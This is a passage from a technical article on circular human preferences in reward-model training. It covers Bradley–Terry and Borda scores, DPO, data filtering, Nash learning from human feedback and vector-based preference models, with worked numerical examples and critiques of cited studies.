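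If the developer samples the three pairs equally often, each response wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A model that could predict 70% for each pair would have a loss of 0.611.

Now suppose the developer samples one of the pairs three times as often as each of the others:

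| Pair sampled more often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A and B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.23 | −0.23 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | C, B, A |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row. The choice of pairs determines the ranking and can put any of the three responses first.

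The second row ranks A above C and C above B, although annotators pick C over A and B over C. This contradicts two of the three majorities, while the order A, B, C would contradict only one. The fit doesn't produce that order because the best-fitting scores give each response as many predicted wins as it actually had. With the extra comparisons between A and B, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%.

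The loss in this case is 0.675, slightly lower than for the three-way tie. A developer who looks only at the loss might conclude that the reward model had learned something about quality.

### Scores as average win rates

When the developer samples every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The orders match because a response with a higher Bradley–Terry score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, and so a higher predicted average win rate. The predicted averages equal the actual ones, so the response also has a higher Borda score.

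The same argument works if each pair consists of two independent draws from a pool of responses. The scores then follow each response's average win rate against a random draw from the pool, so the score a reward model learns for a response depends on which responses the pool contains.

Ranking by averages can go wrong even when there are no circles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with five annotators. Two have the ranking A, B, C and three have the ranking C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, which gives A the highest average:

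| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score 0.31 higher than C's and predicts that annotators will pick A over C 58% of the time. They pick A 40% of the time. Counting circular triads wouldn't reveal this error, because the majority preferences form a ranking with no cycles.

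People could reasonably disagree about whether A should score higher than C. Two of the five annotators rank C last, and none rank A last. Borda scores take this into account, unlike majority comparisons. But the developer may not realise that training a reward model amounts to choosing the Borda rule.

### Training a system on the scores

Small differences in score can have large effects on the trained system. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the optimal model under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model: each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

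Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 0.1. With the scores from the case where A and B are compared more often, the trained system gives A 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%. In 68% of comparisons, annotators would still prefer a system that always gave C. With a weaker penalty (a smaller β), the trained system would give A almost every time.

Sampling all pairs equally often doesn't reliably prevent this, because sampling noise breaks the exact tie in any finite dataset. With 100 comparisons for each pair in the 70% circle, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15. If β is 0.05, a difference of that size makes one response 20 times as likely as the other. So a system trained on a circle may strongly favour one response by chance.

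Repeating the process can make the system favor A, C and B in turn, then A again. If A makes up half of a system's responses and B and C a quarter each, and the developer compares random pairs of them, the new scores are 0.20 for C, 0 for A and −0.20 for B. C scores highest because it beats the most common response. Training then makes C more common, and once C makes up half of the responses, B gets the highest score. After that, A does.

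Dong and colleagues study a similar process, in which each round multiplies a response's probability by an amount that grows with its score. They prove that the process can settle only where all the responses the system still produces have the same score. They call such an end point degenerate because the reward model no longer ranks anything. The same kind of end point also arises without circular preferences. If annotators all agreed on a ranking, the system would approach always giving the best response, and a single response has the same score as itself. With circular preferences, however, the system may never settle.

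### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but not the scores. Raheja and Pochhi show how it works by rearranging the formula for the trained system's probabilities:

score = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

DPO substitutes this expression for the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. The developer can then adjust the chatbot's probabilities directly to fit the comparisons.

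DPO still gives each response one number, which is how much more or less likely the response has become. The differences between these numbers must add up to zero around any circle, but to match the 70% circle, the Bradley–Terry formula would need each response to lead the next by 0.85, for a total of 2.54. If the chatbot can fit the data freely, DPO therefore leads to the same result as the two-stage method. In the example above, the chatbot would also give A 90% of the time.

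Changing the formula may not help. Identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic formula with a squared error. For a pair that splits 70 to 30, the preferred response's ideal lead is 0.4. But three leads of 0.4 around a circle add up to 1.2, and they must add up to zero. With equal sampling, the best fit leaves all three responses where they started.

### When any score can match the majorities

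Liu and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. They say that a score captures the majority preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score, however small the gap. They prove that if no majority vote is tied, such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

A cycle rules out such scores for the same reason as in the jumper example. If there is no cycle, the responses can be ranked to agree with every majority, and numbering them in that order gives the scores. The theorem therefore covers every reward model that gives each response a single number, whatever formula connects scores to choices.

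A cycle doesn't necessarily change what the trained system does. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with majorities of 51% to 53%. The fourth has the highest Borda score, so with equal sampling, the reward model ranks it first. The cycle affects only the ranking of the other three.

### How likely a cycle is

Liu and colleagues then prove that, with at least three annotators, majority preferences become nearly certain to contain a cycle as the number of responses grows. They start with the case where each annotator is equally likely to rank the responses in any order. In that case, the probability of no cycle shrinks at least exponentially with the number of responses.

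With three annotators, any three responses have a 5.6% chance of forming a majority cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate, independent triples, so the chance that at least one is circular is 1 − 0.944¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses and 100 separate triples, it is 99.7%. The chance of a cycle among all the responses is higher, because these calculations leave out most of the possible triples.

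This result concerns only whether at least one cycle exists. The expected share of circular triples stays at 5.6% however many responses there are. A reward model for 300 responses will almost certainly contradict at least one majority preference, but it may not contradict many.

Completely random rankings aren't realistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator's first choice is drawn with probability proportional to weight, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

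Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences. But under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks response i above response j is

weight of i / (weight of i + weight of j)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the weights are Bradley's "worths". If the developer could ask the whole population, every pairwise percentage would fit a set of scores perfectly, and no majority cycle could occur. The cycles in the theorem come from having few annotators.

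For example, take three responses with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The majorities of three random annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance is well under 1 in 1,000. (Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

So the theorem matters most to a developer who wants to represent a particular small panel. If the developer wants to represent the population the panel came from, these cycles are sampling error, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons from many people is a good way to remove that error.

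Cycles that exist in the population, like the earlier ones from three groups with different rankings, are a different problem, because asking more people only makes them clearer. The theorem doesn't show how common such populations are. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting populations had a majority cycle. Real populations aren't random mixtures of rankings, so this figure is only an illustration.

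### Richer representations

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give every response its own score. In practice, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score.

Dong and colleagues show that this affects how the reward model fails. They start with the excess loss, which is the gap between the reward model's loss and the lowest loss possible. In the 70% circle with equal sampling, it is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082. They prove that the excess loss is always the sum of two parts:

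- The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as if they were the same.
- The agreement cost comes from the preferences that remain visible but don't fit any set of scores.

In one example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The embedding can record two yes-or-no features. A has only the first, B has only the second and C has both. If the embedding records only the first feature, A and C look identical. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so on average they appear evenly matched with B. The excess loss is 0.057, all of it embedding loss. If the embedding records both features, the reward model can tell the three responses apart, but no set of scores can reproduce the circular preferences. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

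Dong and colleagues call this a tradeoff because a richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more circles. They tested this on synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements from MT-Bench. They report that as the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

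Cyclic preferences alone don't explain the intermediate minimum, however. If the richer embedding keeps everything in the simpler one, the final layer can ignore the extra features and still produce any scores it could before, so the lowest achievable excess loss can't rise. In the example, it stayed at 0.057. When the total does rise, something else must be the cause, perhaps scores that training didn't fit as well as it could have, or estimates from limited data.

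The decomposition still helps diagnose why a reward model fits badly. A larger model may help if the embedding is the cause, but not if the agreement cost is. Dong and colleagues give a lower bound on the agreement cost, based on adding up the log-odds around each triple. For the 70% circle, this bound is about 30% of the true value, so it can show that a problem exists but may greatly understate its size.

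A high agreement cost doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic. Probabilities of 0.70 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C contain no cycle, but they also produce a high agreement cost because they don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Asking again

The simplest response to a circular triad is to have annotators repeat the comparisons, which makes accidental circles rarer and real ones easier to detect. The earlier judge with odds of 3 to 1 between neighbours produces a circle in 11% of triples. If the judge makes each comparison three times, with independent errors, and the developer uses the majority choice, the rate falls to 4%. For the 70% circle, where the preferences really are circular, the same procedure raises the rate from 37% to 49%.

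Collecting repeated choices on the same pair helps the reward model itself less, because errors of the kind that the Bradley–Terry model expects don't bias the scores, and they average out over a large dataset. If the developer does collect repeats, training on all the choices is better than training on only the majority choice for each pair, because it preserves the difference between a two-to-one majority and a three-to-none one.

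*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper on reward models trained on filtered public data, provides some evidence on a related question. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had annotators check existing comparisons under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of results. Before the check, the reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
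| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and language models to check facts | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators checked a different set of comparisons in each condition. The difference between sets could alone account for up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. Looking at the same responses again seems to help much less than having better information about them.

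### Removing comparisons that form circles

Other developers filter the data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ELSPR* to train a better language-model judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 chatbots, showing it every pair in both orders. If the preference changed with the order, they treated the pair as a tie.

Their method finds groups of responses in which a chain of preferences or ties leads from each response to every other. Within each group, it ranks the responses by their number of wins and keeps only the judgements that agree with this ranking. For the judge who ranks seven responses alphabetically except for picking G over B, the responses B to G form one such group. The method removes G over B, the only judgement that breaks alphabetical order, but it also removes B over C and F over G, because the responses in each of those pairs have the same number of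 wins.

Across the whole dataset, this removed about 20% of the judgements. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full data or the filtered data, and tested it on responses from seven other chatbots:

| Measure | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a group with a circular chain | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human judgements | 66.5% | 67.1% |
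| Correlation with the human ranking of chatbots | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Removing 20% of the judgements at random had little effect on the first measure, so the improvement isn't just a result of using less data.

The percentages in the first row count responses, not triples, and ties can complete a chain, so the percentages can be high even when few triples are circular. For the judge who picked G over B, six of the seven responses (86%) are in such a group, but only 11% of the triples are circular.

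It also isn't clear that removing circles caused the improvement. When a preference changes with the order of presentation, the judgements from the two orders contradict each other, so the filter always removes at least one of them. The trained model may have become more consistent mainly because its training data contained less position bias. A better control would remove only those contradictory judgements and leave the circles in place.

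The judge's agreement with humans rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 test questions. This is little evidence that the filtered data made the judge more accurate, although it did make the judge more consistent.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues filtered on a much larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million comparisons. For most of the data, they used a reward model trained only on comparisons that humans had checked. They kept a comparison if it agreed with this model and with either a second reward model or a group of language-model judges. Reversing the discarded comparisons and adding them back raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

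They say that comparisons forming cycles that contradict the checked data are "corrected or down-weighted". But the filter they describe examines one comparison at a time and doesn't look for cycles, and they don't report how many cycles there were before or after filtering. They report that their labels agreed well with human judgements, which is evidence of better labels but not specifically of fewer cycles.

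### The case for and against filtering

The best argument for filtering is that many circles are mistakes a reward model shouldn't learn from, like the ones GPT-4-Turbo produced when its preferences depended on the order of the responses. Conflicting data can also do harm beyond adding noise. In early experiments, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that mixing comparisons with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting, though they caution that they didn't study this thoroughly.

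Even when circles are mistakes, removing them can distort the scores. The judge from the earlier example, with odds of 3 to 1 between neighbours, picks A over C 90% of the time. If the developer drops every round of three comparisons that forms a circle, A beats C in 95% of the remaining rounds. Circles contain more upsets than other rounds, so dropping them makes the judge look more certain than they are. A system trained on the results will favour A more strongly than it should.

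When a circle is real, filtering with a reward model can be much worse. In the 70% circle with extra comparisons between A and B, the fitted scores rank the responses A, C, B. If the developer keeps only the comparisons that agree with this ranking, 54% of the data remain. The filter removes every choice of C over A and of B over C, which were the majority choices in those pairs. In the filtered data, A always wins, B always loses and there are no circles, so someone who saw only these data would conclude that the annotators agreed completely.

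Filtering can also erase ordinary disagreement. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward model will favour short answers, and a filter based on it will remove the comparisons made by the other 40%. Reversing those comparisons instead would record these annotators as preferring short answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to annotators may not fully capture minority preferences and that a single reward model may favour some kinds of response. Better benchmark scores don't rule out this loss, since benchmarks mostly contain pairs with a clear right answer.

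A reasonable compromise is to remove comparisons that show evidence of error, rather than every circular triad. A developer can discard choices that reverse when the responses swap places, then repeat the comparisons in a sample of the remaining circular triads. If a triad remains circular across repeats, its comparisons should be kept in the data, even though the reward model will fit them badly.

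### Modelling groups of annotators

If a circle comes from pooling people with different rankings, the developer can keep all the data and fit a separate set of scores for each group. For three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, three reward models, one per group, would fit perfectly, while a single model fitted to everyone's data can only produce a tie.

The difficulty is finding the groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. For example, if half of the annotators rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them BAC and half CAB, so a developer who sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell the two populations apart.

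The complete triples that an auditor collects from each annotator can also help here, because an annotator who consistently picks A over B, B over C and A over C has in effect ranked all three. A dataset with one pair per prompt isn't enough unless the developer assumes that people's preferences on different prompts are related.

After finding the groups, the developer still has to decide what the system should do. The system could give each group a different response if it can tell which group a user belongs to. If everyone must get the same response, averaging the three groups' scores brings back the three-way tie. Scoring each group separately also doesn't help with an individual whose own preferences are circular.

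## Training on pairwise preferences without a single score

A developer who doesn't want to force circular preferences into scores can train a model to predict the result of each comparison directly. This model can reproduce a circle exactly, but every response in a circle loses to another, so the developer still has to decide what to train the chatbot to do.

### Nash learning from human feedback

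*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) takes its training target from game theory. The method starts with a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y over y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The developer can start from a language model that already answers questions like "which of these is better?" and train it further on human choices.

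In the 70% circle, this model can predict 70% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.611 that no set of scores could reach. Sampling one pair more often doesn't change the correct prediction for any pair, whereas it could make a reward model rank any of the three responses first. With limited data, though, the predictions will be better for the kinds of pairs that appear most often.

The next step is to treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a distribution over responses. Each policy draws a response to the same prompt, and the preference model gives each response's chance of winning. The developer looks for the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. That rate can't exceed one half, because an opponent can always copy the policy. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy, called the Nash policy, reaches one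 half, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits another 2023 paper with first setting this target. Munos and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Borda scores are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair would therefore rank them in the same order, with scores of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. If the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 0.1, the trained system gives A 98% of the time.

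The Nash policy gives A one sixth of the time, B one sixth and C two thirds. To check this, multiply each response's win rates by those probabilities and add them up:

| Response | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Win rate against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.083 + 0.150 + 0.267 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.017 + 0.083 + 0.400 = 0.50 |
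| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.100 + 0.067 + 0.333 = 0.50 |

Every response wins exactly half the time, so any mixture of them does too.

When three responses form a circle, the policy gives each one with probability proportional to how far the comparison between the other two is from an even split. C gets the highest probability because A against B is 40 points from even, while the other two comparisons are only 10 points from even. If A beat B only 60% of the time, each response would have a probability of one third. Raising A's win rate over B to 90% halves A's probability, because A now easily beats any policy that often gives B, so the policy has to give C more often to counter A.

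Always giving A is defensible if the aim is to do well against a typical alternative, since A wins by a lot and loses by a little. The Nash policy is also defensible because no alternative is preferred to it more than half the time, whereas people prefer C to A 60% of the time.

The percentages in this example add up to 210% around the circle. A mixture of rankings can give at most 200%, so some annotators must be choosing in circles or making errors.

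### When the Nash policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no majority is tied and there is no penalty for drifting, the Nash policy mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to one that always gives the winner. If there isn't one, a majority prefers some other response to any given response, so a policy that always gives the same response can be beaten.

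Cycles alone therefore don't cause mixing. In the earlier example where a fourth response beats three circular ones with majorities of 51% to 53%, the Nash policy always picks the fourth. Even without a Condorcet winner, a response in a cycle may have zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle, with every majority at two to one, and the Nash policy picks three of them with probability one third each and never picks the fourth.

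They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. The chance falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/n with many. They welcome this because a policy that mixes responses can preserve minority preferences. But the proof uses the same Luce model as their result on cycles, so the same caveat applies. In the whole population behind that model, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy would always give it.

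Mixing also gives minorities only limited protection. If 51% of people prefer a short answer and 49% a long one, the Nash policy always gives the short one. In the earlier example, where 45% of judges have the ranking ABC, 30% have BCA and 25% have CAB, the policy gives A 50% of the time, C 40%, and B, the favourite of the second-largest group, only 10%.

### What the penalty changes

Munos and colleagues build the penalty for drifting into the payoff of the game:

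payoff = P(π over π′) − τ × drift of π + τ × drift of π′

Here π and π′ are the two policies, τ is the strength of the penalty, and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from a reference model, usually the starting model. They prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. In that policy, each response's probability is proportional to

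reference probability × exp(win rate against the policy / τ)

This looks like the formula for a system trained on a reward model, except that the win rate against the policy itself replaces the score.

With the penalty, the policy mixes responses even if there is a Condorcet winner. If X beats Y 60% of the time, the reference model gives each response half the time, and τ is 0.1, the policy gives X 73% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always give X.

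The penalty also weakens the guarantee. In the example with 90%, 60% and 60%, if the reference model gives each response equally often and τ is 0.1, the resulting policy gives A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. Always giving C would beat this policy 53% of the time. As τ shrinks, the probabilities approach one sixth each for A and B and two thirds for C.

### Self-play and stability

The Nash policy is easy to calculate for three responses, but a chatbot can give an unlimited number. Self-play methods approach it step by step, using the system's own responses as the competition. In each round of SPPO, a widely used method of this kind, the system writes several responses to each prompt and the preference model estimates how often each one would beat the others. Training then moves the probabilities towards

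new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy)

where η sets the size of the step.

If A, B and C start out equally likely, their win rates in the first round are 60%, 40% and 50%. Self-play therefore favours A first, then C, then B, and repeated training on a reward model can do the same. With very small steps and no penalty, C's share swings between 33% and about 91% without settling, but averages two thirds over time.

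The average of all the rounds does approach the Nash policy, but using it would mean storing every past version of the chatbot. Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the system competes against a blend of its current version and the reference model. They prove that the latest version approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game, with a divergence of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. That guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of training, since with τ at 0.1 it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 0.1. The proof also assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which isn't possible in a language model.

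*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this second limitation by analysing policies with a more realistic set of adjustable parameters. It proves that a simple self-play method converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that the method may be unstable. The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, runs the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier problems, each tied to the previous solution.

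Munos and colleagues tried several versions of the method on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best results came from training against a blend of the current model and the reference model, weighted mostly towards the current model. When the reference model had a weight of one eighth, the judge preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time and to those from plain self-play 59.2% of the time. Training only against the reference model produced summaries that lost to those from RLHF 85% of the time.

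They caution that these results don't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different models of human preferences and one model may have been more accurate. The results also contain a circle, though the margins are so small that it could easily be due to chance. The judge preferred RLHF to plain self-play (51.1%), self-play to a version with a blending weight of one half (50.1%), and that version to RLHF (50.1%).

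### Vectors in place of a score

A preference model that reads two responses together needs 2,016 runs to compare every pair among 64 responses, whereas a reward model needs only 64 runs to score them all. The extra computation matters more when a developer wants to pick the best of many responses than during training with Nash-MD, which compares just two responses at a time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost with a general preference model that reads each response once and gives it a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are

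xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

We can picture each pair of numbers as an arrow from the centre of a circle. A response beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a circular triad. If each arrow has a length of 0.99, the model reproduces the 70% circle exactly:

| Response | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 |
| B | −0.49 | 0.86 |
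| C | −0.49 | −0.86 |

For A against B, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.86 − 0 × (−0.49) = 0.85, and log-odds of 0.85 correspond to a probability of 70%. The other two comparisons give the same result.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where each response's x is its score and its y is 1, so the formula becomes the difference between the two scores. For more complicated preferences, each response can have several arrows, and the model adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough arrows, the model can match any set of pairwise probabilities, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1.

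Swapping two responses only reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the order of presentation can't affect the model's predictions. It may still have affected the human choices in the training data. The language model also processes each response separately, which may make it harder to detect problems such as contradictions between them.

### Separating the ranking from the circle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, published in 2026, combines the two kinds of model. Each response gets both a score and a vector. The log-odds are the difference in scores, as in Bradley–Terry, plus a cyclic part that the vectors determine. This is the same kind of split that HodgeRank makes. Here is how it could represent the example with 90%, 60% and 60%, using scores of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B:

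| Preference | Log-odds | From the scores | From the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | 2.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| B over C (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A (60%) | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The combined model adds scores because a single arrow per response can't represent a circular triad together with a fourth response, D, that beats all three. For D to beat them, their arrows would all have to lie in the half turn on one side of D's arrow, but the arrows of a circular triad are spread too widely to fit in half a turn. In the combined model, D can beat all three if its score is high enough.

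The paper also claims that adding arrows doesn't fully solve this, because for any fixed number of arrows, some circle makes it impossible to put D on top. The proof doesn't establish this, since it fixes the circle's arrows in advance. The same circle could use only the first arrow of each response, and the second could then put D on top. Separate scores may still make such patterns easier to learn, and the experiments give some evidence that they do.

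In theory, the vectors must average zero so that they carry no overall ranking. In one trained model, where each vector had a length of 1, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector part carried some of the overall ranking. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the size of the vector part as a measure of how circular the preferences are.

### The cyclic datasets

To test whether their model can learn circular preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings, changing which attribute decided the winner from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. None of the circles come from annotators' own choices. Each dataset has 216 to 363 examples.

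The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Scores can match at most two of the three choices in any circular triad, so the Bradley–Terry model could have reached at most 66.7%, though Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on, but with different pairs. The result shows that the general preference model can represent circular triads, but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

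*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used the same kind of data, sometimes adding a fourth response that beat the other three on every attribute involved. The combined model learned to put the fourth response first sooner than a general preference model with two arrows per response, and ended with higher accuracy. With only one arrow, the general preference model failed to learn the circular preferences.

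### Whether the gains come from cycles

On ordinary benchmarks, both methods do somewhat better than Bradley–Terry, but cycles may explain little of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on RewardBench, where each item pairs a better response with a worse one. The average score rose from 74.9% with Bradley–Terry to 82.3% with their model when both were built on Gemma 2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% when both were built on Llama 3.1 8B. A test with one pair per prompt contains no circular triads, so these gains must come from something else, such as the extra flexibility of the vectors.

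The larger gain also shrank when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison. With Gemma 2B, the general preference model reached 81.0%, close to the original results for the same vector sizes. But the Bradley–Terry model reached 79.8%, compared with 74.9% originally, which cut the lead from more than 7 points to about 1. Most of the original lead may therefore have come from a poorly trained baseline.

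On RewardBench 2, which has several responses per prompt, the combined model beat the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. The paper highlights the category for questions with several equally good answers, where the combined model scored 74.51% with Llama and the alternatives scored up to 73.53%. Those percentages are consistent with a category of 102 items, in which case the difference would be one item.

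Training chatbots on the preference models gave mixed results. In all 12 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, the general preference model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry, but also to longer answers. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, was lower in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%.

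The combined model did better on this measure. The table shows length-controlled win rates after three rounds of self-play, starting from a chatbot at 33.1%. The columns show which language model the preference model was built on:

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| General preference model | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| Combined model | 43.0% | 40.6% |
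| Combined model with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% |

The last row comes from a training method that starts by emphasising the scores and gradually brings in the vectors. With the paper's default setting, the vectors have a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight on the scores falls from 2 to 1.58. The best results therefore came from giving less weight to the vectors, which represent circles. Swapping the two sets of weights in the Llama version lowered the win rate to 38.7%, below every figure in the table.

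These differences are small and may partly reflect chance. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10, the starting chatbot scored 8.07. The general preference model lowered this to 7.70 with Gemma and 7.55 with Llama. The combined model with changing weights raised it to 8.24 with Gemma but lowered it to 7.86 with Llama.

A more convincing experiment would have annotators repeat each comparison often enough to show which circles are stable. It would then compare the methods on prompts with and without stable circles, and the gains should appear mainly on the prompts with them. Since most measured cycle rates for language-model judges are below about 5%, any benefit averaged over all prompts would probably be small.

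All of these are research experiments on a summarisation system and on chatbots with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They show that developers can train systems this way, but they aren't evidence that companies do so for public chatbots.

### Other ways to share out the responses

Population-proportional alignment, like the Nash policy, mixes responses. It aims to give each response with a probability equal to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data give only an upper limit on that share. Everyone whose favourite is A picks A over every other response, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. A simple version of the method makes each response's probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

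Another option is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The chain starts with any response. Each step draws a challenger at random and keeps whichever of the two a randomly chosen person prefers. In the long run, each response is the current one for a fixed share of the time, and the chatbot gives it with that probability. The process works even when preferences are circular.

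For the groups of 45%, 30% and 25% with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | C | Best win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest Borda score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Nash policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Population-proportional | 45% | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Markov chain | 41% | 33% | 26% | 55% |

Here the population-proportional policy matches the groups exactly, but it can't always do so. In the earlier case where half of the annotators rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA, it gives each response a probability of one third, although no annotator ranks B first.

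If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the challengers come from the reference model, each response's long-run share in the Markov chain is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(score). Ordinary RLHF with a penalty strength of 1 has the same formula, so the chain extends it to circular preferences. But the chain also gives weaker responses more often than a developer might like. With Bradley–Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1 and challengers drawn equally often, the worst response appears 14% of the time, even though a majority prefers each of the other two to it. The Nash policy would always give the best response.

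### Whether users want a random answer

When preferences are circular, any single answer leaves most people preferring some alternative. Mixing answers avoids that, but each user sees only one. In the example with 90%, 60% and 60%, one user in six gets B, although people prefer A to B 90% of the time. The Nash policy sometimes gives B because B beats C, which helps the policy as a whole avoid losing. That benefits a developer whose chatbot competes with others for votes, but it may not matter to the user who got B.

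Liu and colleagues make the best case for mixing when a prompt asks for an opinion, since always giving the same answer can suppress minority views. Random variation is harder to defend when the user needs consistent advice, for example about how to treat an illness. A chatbot could instead ask what the user cares about, or present two options and explain the difference. If the circle comes from groups with different rankings, either approach might give each user the answer they prefer.

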